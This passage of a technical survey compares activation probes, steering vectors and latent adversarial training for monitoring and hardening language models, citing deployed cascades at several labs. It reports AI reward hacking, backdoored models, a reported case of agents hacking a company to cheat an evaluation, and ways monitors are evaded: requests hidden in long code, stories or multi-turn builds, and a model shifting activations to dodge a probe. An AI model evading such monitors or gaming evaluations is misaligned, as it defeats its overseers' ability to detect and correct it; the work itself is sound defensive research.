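All of these experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2024, and none of the later groups tested a model above that size. Larger models may represent dangerous requests more distinctly, which would help the defence. But they are also better at following instructions in code, foreign languages and invented formats, which gives attackers more ways to disguise a request.

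Several groups have independently tested latent adversarial training, and all of them found that it greatly reduces the success of common jailbreaks. But most of these groups used it as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Because the method is very sensitive to its settings, limited tuning may explain some of the reported over-refusal and lost ability.

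Weak attacks could bias the results in the other direction. Merzouk and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly against their trained models, so the attacks could adapt to the defence to some extent. They did not design an attack around the training method itself, and they acknowledge that their results don't show whether the models would withstand one.

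## How probes are trained and how accurate they are

Training has not produced a model that refuses every harmful request, so developers also monitor conversations as they happen. They often use a second language model to read the conversation, but one about as capable as the first can double the running cost. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the model has already computed. In detailed tests published by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI in 2026, good probes performed nearly as well as language-model monitors or better. Each company tested its own system, mostly on data it had produced or bought, and the figures depend heavily on how many false alarms it allowed.

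### Fitting a linear probe

Developers start with texts that have a label $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. They run each text through the model without changing its weights, and save the activation $h$ at a chosen layer. A linear probe consists of a weight vector $w$, with as many numbers as the activation, and a single number $b$. It converts the activation into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

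Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Logistic regression chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Gradient descent lowers it by repeating the step

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i$$

with a similar step for $b$. Each harmful text pulls $w$ towards its activation and each harmless text pushes $w$ away, and the texts that the probe gets most wrong have the most influence.

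For a small example, let activations have two numbers. The first tracks how dangerous the topic is, and the second tracks how academic the formatting looks. The training data has one harmful text at (3, 1) and one harmless text at (1, 3). With $w = (0, 0)$ and $b = 0$, the probe gives both a probability of 50%. One step with $\eta = 1$ gives

$$w = 0.5\,(3, 1) - 0.5\,(1, 3) = (1, -1).$$

The harmful text now scores 2, a probability of 88%, and the harmless one scores −2, a probability of 12%.

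With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, this first training step always points along the difference in means, the same vector that developers would use for steering. Later steps change the vector's direction, because texts that the probe already classifies confidently lose influence. The finished vector only has to separate the two groups, so it may rely on a small but consistent difference and ignore a large, noisy one. This may help explain why probe directions detected concepts well in AxBench but steered the model badly.

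The developers then choose a threshold using texts that were not used in training. For a false positive rate of 1%, they set it at the score that 1% of the harmless texts exceed. The detection rate is the share of harmful texts that exceed the same score. A detection rate means little without its false positive rate, because a low enough threshold would flag every text, including the harmless ones.

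A prompt about the property of interest can also make that property easier to read from the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trains probes on activations from such a prompt. Zou and colleagues looked for directions in a similar way, but without labels.

### From token scores to one verdict

A conversation has an activation for every token, so the probe produces thousands of scores where the developer needs one decision. The simplest solution is to average them. Suppose that harmful tokens score 4, all others score −1, and the system flags a text whose overall score is above zero. With $k$ harmful tokens out of $n$, the average is

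$$\frac{4k - (n-k)}{n} = -1 + \frac{5k}{n},$$

so the system misses any text in which less than a fifth of the tokens are harmful. A passage of 50 harmful tokens is enough to flag a prompt of 200 tokens. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it moves the average from −1 to −0.9975.

Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but makes the result depend on a single token. If one in a million harmless tokens scores above the threshold by chance, a 200-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.02% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

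Other rules fall between these extremes. An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. A rolling window averages over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest of these averages. A moving average mixes each new score $s_t$ into a running value,

$$e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1},$$

and the system flags the text if $e_t$ ever exceeds the threshold. The table applies each rule to the 50-token passage, and to a long harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 6.

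| Rule | Harmful passage, 200 tokens | Harmful passage, 100,000 tokens | Stray token, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Highest score | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Attention (suspicious tokens weigh 100 times as much) | 3.85 | −0.76 | −0.99 |
| Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens | 4 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$, at its peak | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Only the rolling window gets all three right. Attention weights help with short prompts, but 100,000 ordinary tokens still outweigh 50 suspicious ones. The moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives half the weight to the latest token, so it hardly smooths.

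A recurrent probe extends the moving average by keeping a list of numbers, called its state, instead of a single running score. For each token, it computes how much of the state to replace. It can learn to keep information from an earlier message, such as whose server the user wants to reach, and combine it with a later command that looks harmless by itself.

### Attacks inside long prompts

The same problems appear in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any monitor to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The training prompts were short, but the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them code, with the request placed before, after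 or within it.

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. A percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
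| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks, so most of its failure on long attacks is due to prompt length. A probe that used the highest scores caught every long attack but flagged almost half of the long harmless prompts. A probe that used attention within windows of ten tokens kept both errors low, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

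An attention probe trained on long prompts flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and missed 1.3% of the long attacks, which was slightly better than the selected probe. However, training it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit into the processors' memory.

The choice of rule affected the error much more than the random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Picking the best of the 100 typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the averaging probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs. The search independently found the method of using the highest scores, and its final design performed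 about as well as the selected probe.

The selected probe missed 42.5% of the attacks in the last column of the table, twice as many as Flash did. In these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each request in a story. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, while Flash flagged 14.1%. No design was best on every kind of data, so a developer has to decide which errors matter most before choosing one.

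### Rare harm and cascades

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. If 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a probe with a detection rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 93 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 93 | 9,999 | 10,092 |

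Only 93 of the 10,092 flags are right, or 0.9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this share. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 48%, but a probe with such a strict threshold would probably miss far more attacks.

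In a cascade, a language model checks the requests that the probe flags. Suppose it checks the 10,092 flagged requests, correctly flags 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 88 correct flags and 100 false ones, so 47% are right, and the language model has read only 1% of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the harmless requests the probe wrongly flags are no harder than others for the language model to classify. If both made the same mistakes, the second check would remove few false alarms. The cascade also can't recover the seven harmful requests that the probe missed, so developers set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms from it.

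Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system accepts the probe's classification if the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the remaining prompts to a Gemini model. Combining the probe with Gemini Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. The error was lowest when the system sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

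OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic, in which probes come first, followed by a model that reviews cases and an AI agent that investigates them.

### Stopping an answer midway

Anthropic's cascade monitors the model's answers as well as the user's requests. Anthropic's earlier system used separate language models to classify the request and the answer, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore uses classifiers that read the answer together with the request to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

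The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, so the system can stop the answer midway. This makes training harder, because each example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless greeting and only one becomes harmful. The greeting then has label 1 in one example and 0 in the other, so ordinary logistic regression would push its score towards 50%.

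To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the loss at each position $t$ by

$$a_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}},$$

where $z_t$ is the averaged score before the logistic function. If three positions have scores of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe can score the greeting as harmless at almost no penalty, provided that it scores the harmful part highly. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the penalty on the most suspicious passage. This is where the penalty belongs, since one false flag is enough to cut off the answer.

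The probe uses activations from every layer at once but still needs very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters.

Each classifier was calibrated to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and tested on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain information about weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe, slightly more than got past a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Probes did worse when they read fewer layers or were trained without the averaging or the weights. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language-model classifiers did, a difference that does not show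 up in the WildChat refusal rate because every classifier was set to the same rate.

Combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two language models. The probe and the language model disagreed about which exchanges were suspicious more often than two language models did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this combination using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

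In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier built from Haiku. The verdict on those then depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. When Anthropic first reported on monitors of this kind, which use little compute, in 2025, it noted that results on fixed test sets need to be checked by red-teaming with people who adapt to the defence. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four successive systems. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

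| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

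The clearest result is that the system with the probe uses about 1/40 as much computation as the single classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. This system also had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but that rate is based on a single case. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious jailbreaks, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence shows no obvious loss of protection from replacing the small language model with a probe, which cut the computation by a factor of eight. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no single jailbreak got the system with the probe to answer all eight questions in detail.

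The refusal figure for the last system comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Nobody labelled all the traffic, so 0.05% is the share of requests flagged, rightly or wrongly, and not the false positive rate, though the two rates are almost the same if nearly all users are harmless.

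### Finding the harmful part of a session

An AI agent may work for hours on a mostly legitimate task, and a monitor that only flags the whole session doesn't identify which step to block. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent probe designed to identify that step. The probe was built on Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. It has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer. It reduces each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, then updates a state of 128 numbers.

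To label the data, a language model divided 52,387 training conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then worked through a fixed set of questions to decide whether each chunk broke Reflection AI's policy on cyberattacks. This produced over a million labelled chunks. In matched experiments, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at locating harm within a conversation than probes trained on a single label per conversation, but slightly worse at recognising that a conversation contained harm.

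Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text and scored each chunk. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in the validation data, which gave these results on the test data:

| | Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
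| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The main comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, measures how well the monitors locate harm within a conversation. They are nearly equal at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, which somewhat exaggerates its lead in the first row. When the monitors are compared at equal false positive rates of up to 10%, the probe still clearly leads, with a score of 0.884 against 0.781 for Kimi K3, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

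The false alarms were mostly in conversations that also contained real harm. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in those conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged chunks from the harmful conversations, and many did seem harmful, so the probe may have caught things that the labelling model missed.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on a million labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from learning that procedure's quirks. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a language model fine-tuned on the same labels, like the one in Anthropic's cascade.

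A stricter threshold lowers the detection rate considerably. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 80% of harmful conversations and 65% of harmful chunks. These results are therefore worse than the 93% detection with 1% false positives used in the base-rate example.

On other data, the probe's results were closer to Kimi K3's or worse. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole. On standalone requests about cyberattacks, the probe detected 79% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 detected 76% and flagged 2.9%, and it was the better monitor at low false positive rates.

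Alfano and colleagues also replayed 15,507 attacks that an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. Of these, 8.27% had succeeded, but the probe missed only 0.56% that had succeeded. Because the attacks were recorded, the attacker had no feedback from the probe. Even without that feedback, 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test had at least one successful attack that the probe did not flag.

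An alert also has to come in time. In the test data's 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe first gave an alert during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 cases, before it in 279 and after it in 795. The probe gave no alert in the other 168.

The probe slowed Beam only slightly, but by more than the amount of computation would suggest, because it has to score each token before the user sees it. With 64 users at once, Beam's output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared a graphics processor with the model. It fell by 0.6% when the probe had its own processor, which required one extra processor for every four running the model.

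### Reward hacking

Probes can also monitor a model for misbehaviour that no user asked for. One example is reward hacking, where a model gets a good score on a task through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the strongest open models did this in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Its definition is broad and includes copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

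The probes use a direction calculated as the difference in means between simple, artificial examples of code. To check what this direction represents, Goodfire searched ordinary internet text for the passages whose activations lie furthest along it. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated at converting photographs into maps. Neither resembles the code used to find the direction, which is good evidence that it represents a general concept of gaming a test. But a direction that responds to writing *about* cheating may also respond when a model considers a shortcut and rejects it.

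According to Goodfire, which sells tools for reading models' internals, the probes catch reward hacking that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss, and they also work well on data unlike their training data. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* partly supports this, finding that activations reliably distinguished reward hacking from harmless behaviour in several families of fine-tuned models. The signal often appeared early in the model's reasoning, which would let a developer stop a training run before it rewards the model for cheating.

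### Unfamiliar data and misleading cues

The failure on long prompts is an example of distribution shift, which can happen even when training and test data look alike. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of their probe only on conversations from their own automated attacks. It scored 0.937 on new conversations from the same source, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.698 on conversations from real use and outside suppliers. When they replaced part of the training data with conversations of those kinds, the second score rose to 0.836 and the first fell only to 0.930. Developers therefore need training data from the setting where the probe will be used, which is hard to get before a product is released.

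Language models that read text also become less accurate under distribution shift, sometimes more so than probes. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks that involve analysing a model's written reasoning. On data unlike the training data, probes and a simple word-counting classifier both often did better than language models given only a prompt or a few examples. If counting words works as well as a probe, the activations may add little to what is visible in the text. The word-counting classifier is therefore a useful baseline for claims that a probe has found information the text doesn't show.

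A probe can also learn a cue that merely accompanies harm or harmlessness in its training data. In the two-number example, the probe's weight vector is (1, −1), so academic formatting lowers its harm score. A harmful request with academic formatting, at (3, 4), scores −1 and gets a probability of harm of only 27%. In 2024, a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a real case in which academic formatting was more common in the harmless half of some artificial training data, and the researchers could use it to mislead classifiers trained on the activations. Matching the format of harmful and harmless examples helps, as it does with contrast pairs for steering, but only for cues that someone has noticed. Attackers who can keep adapting their prompts to a monitor will look for such cues, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success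 of these adaptive attacks.

Labels are hardest to get when the harm lies in the model's intentions. A request for a weapon is recognisable from the text, but faulty code may be a mistake or sabotage. In 2024, Anthropic tested a way around this problem on backdoored models like the one from Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, which wrote insecure code when the trigger appeared. The probe was built without examples of insecure code, using the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" This direction separated the prompts that triggered the behaviour from the others almost perfectly.

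The researchers could measure this only because they had planted the behaviour and knew what triggered it. Anthropic called it "an important open question" whether such a probe would work on a model that had become deceptive during ordinary training. Using a language model to label conversations, as Alfano and colleagues did, would not settle the question, because a model that hid its intentions well would produce text that looks harmless to the labeller too.

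## Comparing the maturity and reliability of the three methods

Probes are the most mature of the three methods. Developers have publicly described running them on live traffic, while the disclosed uses of steering are mostly in safety testing. The published work on latent adversarial training consists of experiments on small models. Probes are also the easiest to check, although a probe's good results on data similar to its training data are weak evidence of how well it will work against determined attackers.

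A method counts as mature here if developers openly use it, good software exists for it, researchers agree on how to test it, and different groups get similar results. It counts as reliable if its users know how often it fails, and if that rate holds on unfamiliar data and under attack. Maturity and reliability often differ. For example, a company can sensibly deploy a monitor that makes many mistakes if it is cheap to run and a second check catches most of them.

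| | Probes | Steering vectors | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed use | Gemini, Claude traffic, OpenAI's internal monitoring | Safety tests of Claude models | Research experiments |
| Software | Plenty for research, little for live traffic | Plenty for research | Research code |
| Shared tests | Few; companies use private data | AxBench, mainly for simple concepts | Standard jailbreaks, but different graders |
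| Replication | Several companies, broadly similar results | Many groups, mixed results | Several groups, models up to 9 billion parameters |
| Known error rates | For each kind of data tested | For each behaviour tested | For each attack tested |
| Unfamiliar data | Accuracy can fall sharply | Effect often weaker, sometimes reversed | Resists many new attacks, but hardly those disguised as code |
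| Adaptive attackers | A known weakness | Little evidence | Little evidence |

### Disclosed use

The clearest statement about probes comes from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" the company's deployment of probes against cyberattacks in the public version of Gemini. Cost is an obvious reason to use probes, since the researchers estimate that running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same prompts.

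They also argue that developers need monitors because current training doesn't make models refuse harmful requests robustly enough. Their experiments only compare monitors with one another and don't test whether latent adversarial training would make refusals robust enough.

The probes deployed in Gemini may not have the error rates reported in the paper, whose main results come from research versions built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A deployed probe may have been trained on different data, and its threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will accept.

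Anthropic ran its cascade of a probe and a language model on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. This shows that the cascade can handle live traffic, but it is weaker evidence of permanent use than DeepMind's statement.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors internal traffic for misaligned models and unauthorised actions by AI agents. Activation probes are "Layer 0" of this system, and the last steps are a further automated investigation and a human response. According to a LessWrong post, *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes inspect the model's activity at every token it generates and escalate suspicious cases.

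This kind of monitoring addresses a danger that filters on users' requests would miss, because the harmful idea can come from the model. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

The detection rate of a layered system is not the detection rate of its probes. Suppose the probes flag a share $d_1$ of all incidents and the later layers confirm a share $d_2$ of those. If the later layers also find a share $s$ of the incidents that the probes missed, for instance by reading random samples, the whole system detects

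$$D = d_1 d_2 + (1 - d_1)\,s.$$

With $d_1 = 50\%$, $d_2 = 90\%$ and $s = 70\%$, the system catches 80% of incidents even though its probes flag only half. In a strict cascade, $s$ is zero, so the probes must flag at least as many incidents as the whole system catches. Even then, the system's false positive rate is weak evidence about the probes, because the later layers are there to discard the probes' false alarms.

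The best-documented uses of steering are Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The closest steering has come to being used in a product is Anthropic's abandoned plan to use steering vectors in Claude Fable 5.

A company could use steering or latent adversarial training without anyone outside knowing, because neither is visible in the model's answers. Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish their full training methods, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nobody uses these two.

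Still, there are practical reasons to expect probes to spread first. A company can attach a probe to a finished model and switch it off if it causes trouble. Latent adversarial training requires changes to the training software and several extra passes through the model for every weight update. Improving the training data is also a simpler alternative to it.

### Software for live traffic

Researchers have had good tools for reading and changing activations for years, but most of these tools process one experiment at a time. A company's server processes many users' tokens in a single forward pass, and the mix changes at every step. Software that runs a probe there has to work out whose token each activation belongs to. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Khatri works for Wrynx, the company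 behind the library.

The paper also describes a fault that would be easy to miss because it produces no error message. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, a layer returns its MLP output separately from the rest of the residual stream, so a simple hook would capture only the MLP output. A probe trained on the full residual stream would then score vectors unlike any in its training data.

If the server waits for the probe, each token takes longer by roughly the number of activations the probe reads times the time to copy and score each one. A probe that reads three layers at 0.3 milliseconds each adds 0.9 milliseconds per token, or almost a second for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

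The probe can also run alongside the model without delaying it. Activations then wait in a queue that holds 32 entries by default. When the queue is full, the library discards the oldest entry, so an overloaded probe may never process the harmful passage. The operator must also decide whether an answer should continue or stop if a probe takes too long. These choices affect how many attacks get through, so a probe's error rate in deployment can differ from its error rate in the lab, even on identical text.

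*Undercurrent* is at version 0.1.0 and comes without trained probes. By default, it will not run on a model split across several workers, as the largest models usually are. The big companies evidently have their own software, but for everyone else, probing live traffic is still at an early stage. Steering on a shared server also requires tracking which tokens belong to which user, and mistakes are worse there because a vector added to the wrong user's tokens changes that user's answer.

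### Shared tests and replication

Latent adversarial training has the best shared tests of the three, even though it is the least mature in other respects. Most groups attack their models with the same published jailbreaks, check general knowledge on MMLU and measure over-refusal on OR-Bench. The main problem is that automatic graders can give very different scores to the same attack on the same model. For steering, AxBench allows direct comparisons, but mostly of how well a model works a given topic into its answers.

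Probes for detecting misuse have no shared benchmark. DeepMind's test data for false alarms include real user traffic with personal information removed, which the company can hardly publish. Anthropic and Reflection AI also relied mainly on their own data. We therefore can't tell which probe is better by comparing a detection rate of 93% at one company with 80% at another.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat these tests exactly, but several companies have reached the same broad result. DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI built probes on different models, two for cyberattacks and one for weapons, and each found that a probe nearly matched or beat a language-model monitor at a small fraction of the cost. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking extend this to misbehaviour that no user requested.

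In a more direct check, Kramár and colleagues used DeepMind's data to test a moving-average probe that an Anthropic group had proposed in 2025 specifically to help with long prompts. It caught nearly all the long attacks but raised far too many false alarms on long harmless prompts. DeepMind instead selected a design that combines attention with a rolling window from another group's work. Groups are testing and improving one another's probes, which is a good sign of maturity, but a design that works for one company may need changes before it works for the next.

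Replications of steering have been less consistent. When Anthropic repeated its evaluation-awareness test on Opus 4.5, the effects were smaller than on Sonnet 4.5 and harder to distinguish from those of random vectors. Latent adversarial training has reduced the success of common jailbreaks in every independent test, but the measured damage to other abilities has varied widely between tests.

### Unfamiliar data and adaptive attacks

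All three methods work less well on data unlike the data used to build them, but probes are the easiest to repair. Developers can add the new kind of text to the training set and refit the probe, which takes little computation once they have the activations. Doing this greatly improved Reflection AI's probe on real conversations, with almost no loss on the original ones. More data may not fix a steering vector that fails on new prompts, because the model might not represent the behaviour along a single direction. With latent adversarial training, developers have to train the language model again and repeat its safety tests.

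Of the three methods, probes have the strongest evidence of vulnerability to adaptive attacks, partly because researchers have studied this weakness most closely in probes. Kramár and colleagues, whose own techniques barely reduce the vulnerability, cite work arguing that it may be impossible to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts. Published tests of latent adversarial training mostly use standard attacks, so the low attack success rates they report might be higher against an attacker who knew about the defence.

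People seldom use steering to defend against attackers, so this test matters less for it. The exception is when a vector enforces a rule that users tell the model to ignore. In one experiment of this kind, steering worked better than stating the rule in the prompt, but the users followed a script and did not adapt to the vector.

### Counting errors

A probe has one job, so it can fail in only two ways, by missing a harmful text or by flagging a harmless one. Developers can count both on labelled data. If testers find no failures in $n$ independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below $3/n$, because

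$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 5\%.$$

If a probe gives no false alarms on 3,000 harmless texts, its false positive rate on similar texts is probably below 0.1%.

The same formula works for steering and latent adversarial training, but only for one kind of failure at a time. Testers who check 3,000 steered answers for rudeness don't learn whether the model has become worse at arithmetic or easier to jailbreak. They would need a separate test for each possible side effect, and would still miss those that nobody thought of. Both methods have had unexpected side effects. For example, steering vectors for unrelated traits have weakened refusal.

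Developers can also test a probe on live traffic without affecting users, by recording its scores but not acting on them. After a week they know how often it would have interrupted users, and human reviewers can check a sample of the flagged conversations. Testing a steered model on the same traffic requires generating a second answer to every request. For an AI agent, even a second answer isn't enough, because once the steered agent takes a different action from the original one, the recorded session no longer shows what would have happened next.

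A probe leaves the model unchanged, so a company that adds one doesn't have to repeat its tests of the model's other abilities. When the company updates the model, though, it has to retrain the probe, just as it would have to recompute a steering vector, because the same concept may then lie along a different direction.

Researchers can count a probe's errors only if someone can label the data. When nobody can, as with a model's hidden intentions, probes largely lose this advantage over steering and latent adversarial training.

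### Acting on an alert

A probe's errors are easier to count partly because a probe only detects. Even a perfect probe prevents nothing unless another part of the system blocks the answer or alerts a person in time. If a probe flags 90% of attacks and the system's response to those flags stops 70% of the flagged attacks before any harm occurs, the system prevents 63% of all attacks. The response can also cause harm, for instance by cutting off a legitimate user in the middle of a task.

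Probes also protect a model only when they run alongside it. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the probe out, whereas the effects of latent adversarial training are in the weights. An attacker can weaken that protection with further fine-tuning, but this takes some work. A company that releases its model weights therefore has good reason to care about latent adversarial training, even though the method is immature.

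Developers may also be tempted to use a probe's alerts in training, by penalising the model whenever the probe fires. This can reduce the alerts without improving the model. If the probe scores an activation by $w \cdot h$, the model can lower the score by learning to produce

$$h' = h - c\,w$$

for some positive $c$. If the later layers make little use of the direction $w$, the misbehaviour continues and the probe no longer detects it. OpenAI devotes part of its account to monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion". Keeping the probe out of training avoids this particular danger, at the price of leaving the underlying behaviour for some other method to fix.

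Steering can also test whether a representation affects a model's behavior, which probes can't do. A probe for evaluation awareness can show that a model probably represents its situation as a test, but not whether the model would behave worse without that representation. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering the model's activations. The resulting evidence may still be ambiguous, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

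### Detecting and steering with the same direction

In AxBench and in Billa's experiments on facts, good probe directions often steered badly. This gives researchers reason to doubt that a direction controls a concept just because it detects it well. A small calculation shows why detection and steering can require different directions.

Suppose activations for texts about the colour green differ from those for other texts by (4, 1) on average. The later layers use the activation to compute the score of the answer "green". Suppose the gradient of this score with respect to the activation is $g = (0, 2)$, so only the second number affects it. Moving the activation a distance $\alpha$ along a unit vector $u$ then changes the score by about $\alpha\,(g \cdot u)$.

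| Direction $u$ | Gap between the two kinds of text | Change in the answer's score for a push of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Difference in means, (0.97, 0.24) | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The first direction is good for detecting texts about green if the activations vary little for other reasons, but it is useless for changing this answer. The second steers strongly but would need a much cleaner signal to detect anything. The difference in means falls between the two but is mostly useful as a detector.

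In May 2026, Purvi Goel and two colleagues at Anthropic described a similar real case. They worked with features, which are directions extracted from a model by a separate network related to a sparse autoencoder. Two features in similar middle layers both became active on the word "green" and directly promoted words for green. The researchers asked the model for the colour of grass and suppressed each feature in turn. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

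The two features differed in which later features they fed into. The one that changed the answer connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The second feature could therefore steer the model, but only in a context where the model used it.

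To test whether this helps with prediction, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

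| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

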